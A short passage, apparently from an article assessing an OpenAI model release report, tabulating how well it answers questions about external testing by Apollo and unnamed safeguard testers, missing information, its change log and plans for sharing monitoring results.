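| Who checked it, and for how long? | Partly answered. Apollo had three days, and four companies that attacked the safeguards are unnamed. |
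| What is missing, and why? | Partly answered. Many gaps have reasons, but they are scattered, and the training section omits basic facts without comment. |
| What has changed since release? | There is a dated log, but it lacks the old health scores. |
| When will results from real use appear? | OpenAI plans to share more about its monitoring "in the future", without a date. |

It is worth starting with the change log, because a correction there can alter the answer to any of the other questions.
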